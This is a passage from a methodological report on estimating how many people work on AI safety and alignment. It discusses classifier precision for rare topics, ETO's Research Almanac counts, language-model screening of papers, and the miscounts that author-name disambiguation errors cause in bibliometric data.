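Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in the preprint server's main AI section and accepted those that scored above 75%. They chose this cutoff by looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and at individual papers. This step added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they started with. The test results do not show how many of these were about alignment, because relevant papers were much more common in the test than in the AI section.

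### Why rare topics produce so many errors

*Sensitivity* is another word for recall, and *specificity* is the share of irrelevant papers that a classifier rejects. Suppose a collection has 100,000 AI papers and 2% of them are relevant. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% accepts 1,800 of the 2,000 relevant papers. If its specificity is 97%, it also accepts 3% of the 98,000 irrelevant papers, or 2,940. Only 1,800 of the 4,740 papers it accepts (38%) are therefore relevant.

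Both rates sound high, but there are 49 irrelevant papers for every relevant one, so even a small error rate produces more wrong papers than right ones. The same classifier can look much better or worse depending on how common the topic is:

| Share of papers on topic | Right papers flagged | Wrong papers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 2,400 | 88% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 2,940 | 38% |
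| 0.5% | 450 | 2,985 | 13% |

If 2% of papers are about AI safety and 0.5% are about alignment, a classifier for alignment needs a much higher specificity to reach the same precision as a classifier for AI safety. Precision measured on a test set where a fifth of the papers are relevant is a poor guide to the precision of either classifier on the full set of papers.

Wrongly flagged papers also make growth look smaller than it is. If the share of relevant papers doubles from 1% to 2%, the number flagged rises by only 22%, from 3,870 to 4,740.

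Counting authors instead of papers can lower precision further. Suppose each paper has four authors, people in the field wrote two of the relevant papers each, and everyone else appears only once. The 1,800 relevant papers then have 3,600 different authors, while the 2,940 irrelevant ones have 11,760. Precision falls from 38% for papers to 23% for people. Requiring at least two papers per author would remove all 11,760, but in practice it would also remove members of the field with only one paper.

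### The Research Almanac

ETO's Research Almanac uses a classifier to produce one of the largest published counts of AI safety papers. ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with few harmful side effects. This definition is deliberately broad. It includes research on self-driving cars that fail in fog and credit-scoring systems that discriminate, as well as alignment. ETO warns that its figures may cover a different body of research from the one that people with a narrower definition have in mind.

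The definition is also narrower than some people would expect. It normally excludes research agendas, most work on privacy, and arguments about what fairness means. Articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future research are less likely to count. Applied strictly, these rules could exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the field's best-known papers, because it sets out a research agenda.

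ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, the database behind the Almanac, explains how staff built the classifier. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these and agreed 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on words in the text, and used them to roughly label the articles they had read and 15,000 others. They trained the final classifier on these rough labels. On articles that people had labelled, its precision was 73.1% and its recall was 79.8%.

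According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the classifier found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Adjusting for the measured precision and recall gives 45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 41,000. But some of the labelled articles came from conferences and workshops related to safety, so relevant articles were probably more common among them than in AI research generally, and the precision for the 45,000 could be lower.

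A small change in the error rate would make a large difference. With a recall of 80%, the classifier could flag 2% of AI articles in either of these situations:

| Share of irrelevant articles wrongly accepted | Precision | Actual number of AI safety articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 75% | about 42,000 |
| 1% | 51% | about 28,000 |

Someone would have to label a random sample of the 45,000 to find out which is closer.

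The Almanac now covers 2019 to 2024. Its AI safety page lists 11,829 articles with authors at US organisations, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. For AI as a whole, ETO lists 261,681 US articles, or 14% of the total, which implies about 1.9 million worldwide. AI safety's share of AI articles is therefore about 3%, compared with about 2% in the earlier version.

Part of this difference may come from changes in the data rather than in the field. In the earlier version, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had US authors. The current figure is lower, even though the period now leaves out 2018, when far fewer people worked on the subject, and includes 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better data on authors' employers, which may explain the drop.

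The Almanac counts articles, and its database is less suitable for counting people because ETO has no author names for 21% of the articles in the full database, which covers all subjects. Data for the latest two years may also be substantially incomplete. The AI safety figures include only articles with English titles or abstracts, and leave out research that isn't public.

### Asking a language model to apply a definition

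Language models can now sort papers using a written definition, without training on labelled examples. Silva and Oduro used this approach in November 2026 to compare research on AI safety and AI ethics. They collected the main papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. They left out journals, workshops and preprints, so authors who publish only there are missing.

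In the first stage, a quick screen, the model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because a later stage could remove papers included by mistake but not recover missed ones. This gave 3,172 safety papers. In the second stage, a model read each title and abstract again with more detailed instructions and judged how central safety was to the paper. Removing papers where safety was peripheral left 2,182.

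To test the screen, Silva and Oduro had a different company's model repeat it on 400 papers. With the sample weighted to match the full collection, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. One of the researchers then judged the 30 papers on which the models disagreed. The first model was wrong on 18, all of which it should have dropped. These errors fit its instruction to keep doubtful papers. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so the test does not measure precision or recall.

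The definition of safety affected the results far more than the choice of model. With the second model, the screen would have kept 12.5% of all papers instead of 12.1%. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's screen put only 27% in that category, with 31% in reliability and explanation and 32% in general machine learning. Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition, centred on highly capable AI systems, that leaves out most work on making specialised models robust.

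Even the 2,182 papers include more than alignment research. The largest group, 761 papers, is about interpretability. Another 398 are mainly about training models to behave as intended, and 113 are about *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Counting only these last two groups as alignment would give 511 papers, less than a quarter of the total.

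### Checking the result and correcting the total

An analyst can check any of these methods by labelling two random samples, one of accepted papers and one of rejected papers:

1. Write down the definition and try it on some papers that are not in the samples.
2. Draw the two samples and mix them, so that the people labelling them cannot see what the method decided.
3. Have at least two people label every paper, and record where they disagree.
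4. Multiply the number of accepted papers by the share of their sample that is on topic. Do the same for the rejected papers, and add the two results.

In the collection of 100,000 papers, the classifier accepted 4,740 and rejected 95,260. Suppose 114 of 300 accepted papers are on topic, and 2 of 1,000 rejected ones. The corrected total is

4,740 × 114/300 + 95,260 × 2/1,000 ≈ 1,800 + 190 = 1,990,

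which is very close to the true figure of 2,000.

Relevant papers are harder to count among the rejected papers than among the accepted ones. The 95% range for the number of relevant papers is about 1,540 to 2,060 among accepted papers and about 20 to 690 among rejected papers, even though the analyst checked more than three times as many rejected papers. If the analyst had checked only 300 rejected papers and found none on topic, there could still be about 950 relevant papers among the rest.

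Sampling more heavily from papers just below the cutoff can help, because many of the missed papers are likely to be there, but the analyst then has to treat these papers as a separate group in the calculation. Measuring recall against an independent list, as with lists of people, takes less work. If the classifier accepted 90 of 100 relevant papers from a research programme's publication list, its recall is about 90%, and 1,800 ÷ 0.9 again gives 2,000. As before, a list of well-known papers would make the estimate too low.

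When two people disagree about a paper, the analyst can calculate the total with and without it. The same labelling can also separate alignment from AI safety. If 30 of the 300 labelled papers from the accepted set are about alignment, the whole set has about 470 alignment papers. Any alignment papers among those rejected would add to that total.

Anyone can run this check on ETO's classifier. ETO's *Documentation* for the Emerging Technology Overlay describes a public file of the classifier's results for papers in OpenAlex, a free database of research. The file marks each paper as true or false for AI safety, or leaves the field blank if an earlier classifier labeled the paper as not about AI. A full check also needs a sample of the blank group, because any safety papers in it never reached the safety classifier.

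Precision may be lower for a count of people, so the analyst should also draw names at random from the accepted papers' combined author list and check what each person works on.

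## Telling apart authors with similar names

Every estimate so far assumes that each entry on a list stands for exactly one person. Databases use *author records* for this, each meant to hold all of one person's papers and nobody else's. A *split error* spreads one person's papers over two or more records, while a *merge error* puts papers by different people in the same record as if one person had written them all.

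### How the errors arise

One author is often split into several because their name appears in different forms. *Scale-free identity* (2024) reports that Luis Nunes Amaral is in the Web of Science database under three forms, depending on which of his names he shortened. A Chinese name can also be transliterated in more than one way, and *Recent Developments in Deep Learning-based Author Name Disambiguation* (2025) gives the example of Mao Zedong and Mao Tse-tung. People also change their names when they marry or change religion.

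Someone who posts about alignment on a forum under a username and publishes papers under a legal name will appear twice on a list that combines forum posters and paper authors. A username usually comes without an employer or an email address, so a program has little to match. The analyst has to look for a profile that gives the person's real name, or a post in which they mention their own paper.

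Merges happen because people share names, and initials make this worse by turning both Jun Smith and Jane Smith into "J. Smith". Chinese names are especially prone to merging. She, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* that the 100 most common surnames cover about 87% of China's population. Chinese names also rarely include a middle name to help tell people apart. International databases write them in pinyin, the standard Latin-alphabet spelling, which makes many different names look the same. "Wang Wei" can stand for at least three names written in different Chinese characters. In a collection of Chinese physics papers, She and colleagues found 81,177 different names in characters but only 68,601 in pinyin.

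### A total that is nearly right

Suppose a field has 1,000 people. A database splits 100 of them into two records each and merges another 150 in pairs. The other 750 have correct records. The database then has 200 + 75 + 750 = 1,025 records, so the count is only 2.5% too high, even though 250 people have incorrect records.

The total is close because the 100 extra records from splits mostly offset the 75 lost to merges. If the database later fixed the merges but not the splits, the count would rise to 1,100 even if no one had joined the field.

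The errors also stop offsetting each other when the analyst sets a minimum number of papers. With a minimum of two, a person whose two papers are split between two records drops out, while two people with one paper each stay on the list as a single author if they share a record. Splits can also hide matches between two lists, which makes a capture–recapture estimate too high.

### How disambiguation works

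*Author disambiguation* means deciding which names on which papers belong to the same person. It usually takes four steps:

1. Group names that could belong to one person, such as "Smith, J." and "Smith, John L.", to avoid comparing every author with every other.
2. Compare the papers in each group two at a time. Shared coauthors, the same employer, similar topics and a citation from one paper to the other all suggest the same person.
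3. Cluster the papers that match, and make each cluster an author record.
4. Check a sample against known identities, such as those in ORCID, a register where researchers create their own identifier and list their own papers.

In *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, Kim and Diesner (2015) used a points system for the second step. A shared coauthor adds 1 point if both papers give the full name, or 0.3 if either gives only initials. The fraction of words that the employers' names have in common is added to the score, and a matching email name adds 1 point. Two papers with identical author names need more than 0.5 points to count as one person's work. Suppose two papers by "Lee, H." share a coauthor listed as "Kim, J.", and the employers' names have one word in six in common. The papers score 0.3 + 0.17 = 0.47, close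 enough to the threshold that Kim and Diesner would have checked them by hand.

A mistake in the second step can cause more mistakes in the third. If a program joins all papers connected by a chain of matches, one false match between papers by two different people called H. Lee puts all of both people's papers into one record.

She and colleagues used a simpler rule that requires passing only one of four tests. Of the 35,873 names in Chinese characters that appeared on at least two papers, the program assigned 15,583 to a single person each based on shared coauthors, another 6,327 based on employers, and fewer than 400 based on topic or citations. It divided the remaining 13,580 names among 38,814 people.

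Two native speakers then checked 80 pairs of papers whose author names matched when written in characters. The program had judged 40 pairs to be by the same person and 40 to be by different people. It was right about all of the first 40, but a sample this small cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 7%. It was wrong about 10 of the second 40. The program therefore erred mainly by counting one person as several, so its total of 106,411 people is probably too high.

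Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026) point out in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* that standard accuracy scores do not explicitly separate merges from splits. They propose a separate measure for each, which would help an analyst choose a method for a particular use.

### When coauthors decide who is who

Coauthors are often the best evidence of an author's identity, but relying on them is circular, because determining whether two papers share a coauthor requires identifying the coauthors first. *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (Velden, Haque and Lagoze, 2011) gives the example of two papers by "Lee, H.", each with a coauthor called Li. Li is such a common surname that the match is only weak evidence that the same Lee wrote both papers.

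Splitting one author into two records also makes the network less reliable. Suppose a researcher leaves a university for a company and starts writing with entirely new people. A rule that merges records only if they share a coauthor will give her two records, one in each group, and the network will be missing the link she forms between the two groups.

Velden and colleagues treated two papers as the work of one author if they shared a coauthor or if one cited the other. They treated all papers under a rare surname as one person's. They checked the results by hand for split errors, which divide one person's papers among several authors, and merge errors, which combine several people's papers under one author. They found that 15.9% of names still had only split errors, 2.6% had only merge errors and 4.6% had both. They attribute the splits partly to people changing jobs and to senior researchers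 whose students come and go. An analyst studying how groups connect should therefore check people who change employers using evidence other than coauthors, such as a CV or an ORCID record.

### False bridges

Merging two people into one author record does more harm in a coauthorship snowball than in a plain count. Suppose a database has merged two people called Wei Wang, an alignment researcher and a chemist. The merge doesn't affect a plain count of alignment authors, because the record still represents one member of the field.

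In a snowball, the record becomes a *false bridge* between two groups that have never worked together. Suppose each Wei Wang has 20 coauthors, and the alignment researcher has written with one of the seeds:

- **Wave 1:** The search finds the merged record through the seed. The record passes the relevance test because some of its papers are about alignment.
- **Wave 2:** The search follows all the papers in the record. It reaches the alignment researcher's other 19 coauthors, as it should, but also the chemist's 20.
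- **Wave 3:** Each of those 20 chemists leads to 19 more people, or up to 380 in total.

If the analyst doesn't test for relevance after the first wave, one wrong record can add as many as 400 names to the list. A test that wrongly passes 5% of outsiders would admit about one of the 20 chemists in the second wave and about one of that chemist's 19 other coauthors in the third. The analyst would also have to test about 40 people who should never have been candidates.

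Merging two alignment researchers into one record does less damage. The count is one too low, but the false link leads to people who may belong on the list. Splitting one person across several records can make a snowball search miss people, because it may find only one of those records and follow only the coauthors listed there.

Following only the on-topic papers in each record prevents most of this damage because the search skips the chemist's papers, but it doesn't help when both people work in machine learning.

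Some author records are so large that a snowball search should never follow them. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found an OpenAlex record for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, which is one a day for 52 years. OpenAlex also has a placeholder called the "NULL author" for papers whose author names were missing or unusable and papers by people who asked OpenAlex to remove their profiles. Following this record would make the search jump between unrelated subjects.

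### What initials do to a network

Many coauthorship studies have identified people by surname and initials. Newman used two versions of this method in his networks from the 1990s. The first-initial rule treats "Smith, J. A." and "Smith, J. B." as one person. The all-initials rule separates them, but also separates "Smith, J. A." from "Smith, J.", who may be the same person. Newman assumed that the true number of authors lies between the two counts.

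Kim and Diesner tested this on papers from 2012 in five fields and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), an interdisciplinary journal. They took about 3,800 to 5,600 papers from each, leaving out papers with one author or with 100 or more. They identified the authors with their points system and some checks by hand, then compared the result with what initials alone would give.

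| Field or journal | Authors | Change with first initial | Change with all initials | Share of authors in largest component | Same share with first initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 24,639 | −13% | −4% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Computer science | 15,932 | −21% | −7% | 10% | 47% |
| Nanoscience | 25,535 | −31% | −14% | 54% | 82% |
| Neuroscience | 27,281 | −11% | −3% | 61% | 86% |
| Physics | 17,496 | −13% | −5% | 67% | 82% |
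| *PNAS* | 25,915 | −15% | −5% | 5% | 74% |

Both rules gave too few authors in all six collections, so the true number was never between them. Nearly all the errors involved merges. Even the all-initials rule, which came within 3% of the correct total in neuroscience, misidentified 8% of the people there.

Merging different authors with similar names distorted the networks much more than the counts. In biology, the first-initial rule lowered the author count by 13% but expanded the largest connected component from under 1% of authors to almost half. An analyst who followed coauthor links through that component would reach thousands of people with no real connection to the seeds.

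Kim, Kim and Diesner (2014), in *The Impact of Name Ambiguity on Properties of Coauthorship Networks*, found larger losses in DBLP, a bigger collection covering computer science, which listed 775,854 authors on coauthored journal papers. Identifying authors by surname and all initials reduced this count by 30%, and using only the first initial reduced it by 43%. The largest component grew only from 85% of authors to 95%, because most authors already belonged to it. Newman's figure of about 1.4 million out of 1.5 million biomedical authors in one component is therefore probably too high, but most of them may really have been connected.

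### Errors concentrate between groups

Velden and colleagues studied which authors in a network are most likely to be several people merged into one record. They collected 29,905 papers from a specialty in physical chemistry, identified authors by surname and initials, and kept authors with at least two papers. They then used an algorithm to cluster authors who often wrote together.

They then gave each author one of seven roles, based on the author's links inside their own cluster and how widely their links spread across other clusters. A *hub* has many more links inside its own cluster than the average author there. The team checked 571 names by hand to see whether each belonged to a single person.

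| Role | Hub? | Links to other clusters | Names in the network | Names that stand for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-peripheral | No | None | 5,167 | 98.0% |
| Peripheral | No | Few | 8,245 | 80.4% |
| Connector | No | More | 2,527 | 51.5% |
| Satellite connector | No | Most widely spread | 611 | 22.5% |
| Provincial hub | Yes | None | 195 | 88.9% |
| Connector hub | Yes | Some | 257 | 72.7% |
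| Global hub | Yes | Most widely spread | 34 | 32.1% |

More than three quarters of the satellite connectors, the names that seemed to link many groups, were each several people recorded as one. A merged record has the coauthors of everyone in it, so it appears to connect separate groups. About 80% of names overall were correct, which could make the data look adequate for a rough count despite these errors.

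After the team separated the merged names, the number of authors in the network barely changed, going from 18,419 to 18,411, partly because the team had excluded most people with only one paper. But the share of authors in the largest component fell from 94% to 76%.

In the Columbia students' network of AI safety papers, authors with high betweenness looked like good seeds because they connect different groups. But some of them may be several people with similar names merged into one, so an analyst should check them by hand before using them as seeds.

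### Estimating merges with a model

Checking names by hand is slow, so Xie (2017), in *Assessing the level of merging errors for coauthorship data*, tried to estimate the number of merged people statistically. The model uses Bayesian statistics, which revises an initial guess as evidence comes in. It takes all the papers in a record, two at a time, and estimates the share of pairs, *ρ*, in which the author is the same person. For a record with *n* papers, the estimated number of people is

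(1 − *ρ*)*n* + *ρ*.

If every pair matches, *ρ* is 1 and the record holds one person. If no pairs match, it holds *n* people.

Xie tested the model using shared coauthors as evidence of whether two papers were by the same person. One dataset had 28,321 mathematics papers by 2,946 authors, identified by hand. The model estimated 30,943 authors, more than ten times too many. The papers had only 1.2 authors on average, so most pairs of papers had no coauthor in common, which in the model makes it more likely that they are by different people.

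The formula can also overcount people even when the model is right about every pair of papers. Suppose a record merges two people with five papers each. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are by the same person, so *ρ* is 0.44 and the formula gives six people instead of two. Xie concluded that coauthors' surnames and first initials carried no useful information in these datasets overall. The model may still help find suspicious records if it has better evidence, but it cannot correct a count.

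### Some researchers are easier to miscount

The first-initial rule misidentifies authors with Asian surnames more often than others. In the biology papers Kim and Diesner studied, they were 17% of authors but 62% of those misidentified. In nanoscience they were 41% of authors and 90% of those misidentified. A count based on initials would therefore make research communities in China or Korea look too small compared with those in Europe or North America, and make their members look unusually well connected. When Velden and colleagues corrected their network of groups that often work together, the share of groups with Asian affiliations fell from 43% to 19%.

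Author records can inflate the estimated size of a community when they split one person into several. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, looked up 900 researchers from China and 900 from the United States in OpenAlex. Of the researchers from China, 87 had more than one record and 72 had none. For the United States, the figures were 54 and 108. These figures are rough because the study used language models to build its reference list and included only corresponding authors in leading journals.

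The quality of author records may also differ between men and women. In *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, Zhou and Sun (2024) found slightly more signs of error in OpenAlex's records for women who began publishing before about 2008. They do not know the cause, but changed surnames are one possible explanation. Kim and Diesner noted that neither initials nor algorithms handled changed surnames adequately.

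### Author records in 2026

OpenAlex makes both errors on a large scale. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared the October 2026 versions of OpenAlex and Dimensions, a commercial database. Among researchers whose ORCID and Dimensions records listed exactly the same papers, OpenAlex listed more papers for 39.2% and fewer for 23.3%. Merging can only add papers to a record, so the imbalance suggests that OpenAlex often merges different people. About 138,000 OpenAlex author records also cover more than 40 institutions each, compared with about 4,000 in Dimensions.

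Another test used publication lists kept by 30 institutions. Of the researchers Porter could match, 35.1% had more than one record in OpenAlex, compared with 19.6% in Dimensions.

Porter works for the company that owns Dimensions, and the tests may favour Dimensions. Dimensions uses ORCID data to build its records, so both can miss the same paper, which would make OpenAlex look wrong for including it. The institutions' lists may also draw on Dimensions. In addition, 28 of the 30 institutions are in mostly English-speaking research systems. These problems make the comparison between the databases less certain, but they don't explain why so many researchers have several OpenAlex records.

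Splits are probably the bigger problem for a plain count from OpenAlex, because so many people have extra records, but merges are more dangerous for a snowball. Splits can also make a field appear to grow. Porter took papers that Dimensions had added to reliable records over the past year, and found that OpenAlex credited only 79% of them to the same researcher. Most of the rest were in records that OpenAlex had created since November 2025, nearly all with three papers or fewer. An analyst could easily mistake these for new researchers.

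Zhou and Sun found a similar sign among 5.8 million biomedical authors in OpenAlex who had been last author on at least one paper, a position that usually goes to the head of a research group. About 62% first held that position in the year their record began. A stray record for an established scientist would produce this pattern. But errors may not explain all of it, because about 40% of authors with an ORCID identifier also showed the pattern, compared with more than 70% of those without one.

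OpenAlex planned to finish a complete rewrite of its disambiguation system by the end of March 2026 (OpenAlex, 2026), but its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reported that the work was unfinished. By then, OpenAlex had split about 3.2 million merged records that contained conflicting ORCID identifiers. Such repairs change the number of authors in the database even if the community stays the same, so an analyst should use a single version, as with the Map of Science.

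ORCID cannot settle every case. An ORCID profile lists a person's papers but not which name on each paper is theirs. Priem (2024) explained this in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, after OpenAlex imported the data and introduced new errors. Coverage is also incomplete. In Choi's transportation research, only 56% of the author entries on papers had an ORCID identifier. He used these identifiers to join several thousand OpenAlex records, then found 164 more suspected splits, including some where OpenAlex had attached the wrong identifier.

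Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, and DBLP also cover AI research. No recent evaluation seems to show whether splits or merges are more common in either one. DBLP uses full names where it can, and its staff check suspicious records by hand. Kim and colleagues used DBLP as the standard for judging initials, but Kim and Diesner later acknowledged that its accuracy had not been tested.

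### Correcting the count

An analyst can correct for merged and split records by checking a random sample of author records. A record that holds all of one person's papers counts as 1. A merged record counts as the number of people in it who belong to the field. If a person has two records on the list, each counts as ½, and if they have three, each counts as ⅓. The corrected total is the number of records on the list multiplied by the average value in the sample.

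In the invented field with 1,025 records, a typical sample of 205 would contain 150 correct records, 15 that each merge two people, and 40 that belong to people split across two records. Counting these as 1, 2 and ½ people each gives 150 + 30 + 20 = 200 people in the sample, so the estimate for the field is 1,025 × 200/205 = 1,000 people.

The hardest part is finding a person's other records, which may use a different form of their name. The analyst can start from a CV or personal website and check which record contains each paper listed there. If the analyst misses some records, the corrected total will still be too high.

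## From authors to people doing the work

Even with exactly one record per person, a list of authors differs from a list of the people doing the work. It includes people who helped with a single paper, have left the field, or mainly work on something else, as well as minor contributors to papers with long author lists. Counting them all overstates the size of the workforce. The list also leaves out staff who never publish, which lowers the count.

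### AI safety authors with at least two papers

Requiring at least two papers per author reduced Roytburg and Miller's list of AI safety and AI ethics authors from 20,690 to 4,564. They had collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their keywords matched 11,831 of these, and a language model kept the 6,442 whose main topic it judged to be safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

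Roytburg and Miller labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers. "Safety only" authors matched keywords only from the safety list, and "mixed" authors matched keywords from both lists.

| Authors | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| With one paper | 8,401 | 6,261 | 1,464 | 16,126 |
| With at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

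Requiring two papers changes no author's label, but it removes 87% of the safety-only authors and only 39% of the mixed ones, so the mixed share rises from 18.3% to 51.0%. An author with one paper is mixed only if that paper matches both keyword lists, as about 9% do, and each further paper is another chance to match the other list. The ethics keywords include "misinformation" and "copyright", so a safety specialist with ten papers counts as mixed if one of them mentions either.

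The number of safety authors therefore depends heavily on who is counted. There are 1,233 safety-only authors with at least two papers. Including mixed authors raises the count to 3,561, and also dropping the two-paper minimum raises it to 13,426, almost 11 times the lowest figure. All three figures cover AI safety, not just alignment.

Many of the people with one paper may be newcomers. Almost half of the papers (3,146) are from 2024 and 2025, according to Roytburg and Miller's yearly figures. The data also lack the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. Someone who started in 2024 had little time to publish a second paper that the study would include.

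Roytburg and Miller used the two-paper minimum because the coauthorship network was too sparse to analyse with everyone included, not to define who belongs to the field. They acknowledge that their conclusions may not represent newcomers well.

They left out preprints partly to avoid distorting the network. They also point out that preprints have not passed peer review, and that many later appear at conferences, so the same work could count twice.

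A distorted network matters less for a headcount, and an analyst can remove duplicate versions of a paper. But leaving out preprints lowers the count, probably more for alignment than for most subjects, because so much alignment work appears outside conferences. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their data excludes preprints, journals, company reports and anything from before 2020, and that a different definition of safety or ethics could give different numbers.

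### People who publish once

One-time authors are common throughout science. *Transience and Continuance in Scientific Authorship* (Price and Gürsey, 1975) followed 506 authors through seven yearly indexes covering all the sciences, from 1964 to 1970. Price and Gürsey chose everyone listed alphabetically from "Pah" to "Palecek" because that range had no common surname under which several people might be counted as one. Of the 506, 281 (56%) appeared in only one year and 19 appeared in all seven.

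*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Of 15.2 million author records from 1996 to 2011, 58.2% had papers in only one year. Just 150,608, or 1%, had papers in all 16 years, but these authors contributed to 41.7% of all papers.

Publishing every year is too strict a test of who works in a field. Another 73,145 authors missed only one year, and requiring a paper only every two years tripled the group to 465,181.

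In a single field or conference, the share of authors who appear only once also depends on how broad the collection is. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) gives figures for computer science and for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (2026) and *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) each cover one conference.

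| Collection | Authors who appear once |
|---|---|
| All computer science | 46% |
| NLP | 58% |
| A conference on learning analytics | 70% |
| AI safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences | 78% |
| A Brazilian AI conference (one edition, not one paper) | 80.5% |

Someone who appears only once in a narrow collection may publish regularly elsewhere. Price and Gürsey used indexes that covered every science, so people who appeared in them only once had probably stopped publishing research altogether.

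Including all authors with only one paper makes a count of long-term researchers too high, but removing them all makes it too low, because some have only just started. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) followed people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022. Of those whose first paper had an experienced coauthor, 71% published again within three years, compared with 52% of those who started in a team of only newcomers. The study drew its authors from arXiv, which may favour people who stay in research. Even so, an analyst should not treat last year's new authors as one-time authors.

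### Choosing a minimum number of papers

Some published minimum paper counts were chosen for reasons unrelated to who belongs to a field. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* shows 173 connected authors, out of 4,901, in a network diagram limited to people with at least five papers. The caption gives the reason for the minimum as "for better readability". The survey's own breakdown lists about 218 authors with five or more papers. The other 45 or so are probably missing from the diagram because they have no coauthorship link to the rest. An analyst who used 173 as the size of the core community would be excluding productive people because they work separately.

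Other studies define core authors as those with at least 0.749 × √*n*<sub>max</sub> papers, a formula they credit to Price, where *n*<sub>max</sub> is the number written by the most productive author. In *Dispersion and Disparity*, a study of research on climate communication, the top author had nine papers. The formula gives 2.25, which the study rounds up to three, leaving 16 core authors. If the top author had written 17 papers, everyone would have needed at least four. Mistakenly merging another person's papers into the top author's record could have the same effect.

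The same approach gives a minimum of three papers in *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies*, which 309 of 14,660 authors meet, and a minimum of eight in *A bibliometric and visual analysis of colorectal cancer liver metastasis research*, which 869 of 44,435 meet. Both groups are about 2% of authors. They are useful for finding leading researchers but far too small to represent everyone who works on a subject.

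A minimum of two papers is much easier to meet over six years than over one, so analysts who compare fields or years should use periods of the same length.

### People who have left, and people between papers

An author list that covers many years includes everyone who has since left the community. According to Li and colleagues, about 788,000 people posted computer science papers on arXiv between 2010 and 2025, but only about 309,000 did so in 2025. Of the roughly 155,600 authors active in 2021, 87,539 (56%) had no computer science paper there in 2025. At the learning analytics conference, 47.5% of all authors had published nothing in the past five years.

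A count of one year's authors misses people who are still working but posted no paper that year. The 2025 authors included 36,574 people who had first posted a computer science paper before 2021 but posted none in 2021.

Price and Gürsey estimated how many established researchers don't publish in a given year. Suppose a field has *C* established researchers, each with probability *p* of publishing in any given year. The number who publish two years in a row is *Cp*², and the number who publish in one year but not the year before is *Cp*(1 − *p*). For every 100 authors who published in 1967, these numbers were about 41 and 20. Dividing the first by the second gives *p*/(1 − *p*) ≈ 2, so *p* is about 2/3 and *C* is about 91. Of those 91 researchers, 61 published in 1967 and 30 did not.

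Their final model allows for growth and raises the 30 to 33. For every 100 people who publish in a year:

- 67 are established researchers;
- 11 are newcomers who will continue;
- 22 are newcomers who will not publish in any other year.

Removing the 22 and adding the 33 established researchers who published nothing gives 111, so the two errors largely cancel. The figures are rough because Price and Gürsey had no data on how many people stop publishing each year and assumed 4%. The balance could be very different in a fast-growing field such as AI, where newcomers are a larger share of authors.

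Their data also suggest how long to wait before deciding that someone has left. Of the 96 people who published in 1964, 71 published again by 1970. Of those 71, 48 did so the next year, 62 within two years and 67 within three. Counting everyone with a relevant paper in the past three years would keep most people who are between papers, but would also include some who have recently left. In a study of research on biological clocks, *TeamTree analysis* notes that the number who have left is always least certain for the latest years.

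### People who mainly work on something else

Some authors are still active in research but spend little time on the subject. Gordon (2007), in *Transient and continuant authors in a research field*, found that most of the literature on terrorism came from people who wrote one or two articles and moved on. Even lists of the most prolific terrorism researchers included many whose main interest was another discipline. Counting each of these people as a full member overstates the size of the workforce.

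One way to identify specialists is by the share of their papers on the subject. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, began with 50,552 authors who had published at NLP, machine learning or general AI venues between 2015 and 2020. He kept those with at least three NLP papers that made up at least half of their output, which left 5,403. To exclude people who had left the field, he also required an NLP paper from 2021 or later, which reduced the group to 4,181. Many of the original 50,552 were never NLP researchers, so the drop does not show what share of NLP authors are specialists.

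Jurgens measured output only at the 23 venues he studied, so a doctor with three NLP papers there and 40 in medical journals could look like an NLP specialist. An analyst who uses this test needs each person's full publication list, and a merge error in that list can make a specialist look like a generalist.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) assigns each author, year by year, to whichever of three areas of computer science has most of their papers. This allows people to change fields, but it puts all of a person's work for the year in one area. If ten people each spend 40% of their time on alignment and 60% on another subject, and their papers reflect this, a majority rule counts none of them as alignment researchers, even though together they do as much alignment work as four people working on it full time.

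### Long author lists

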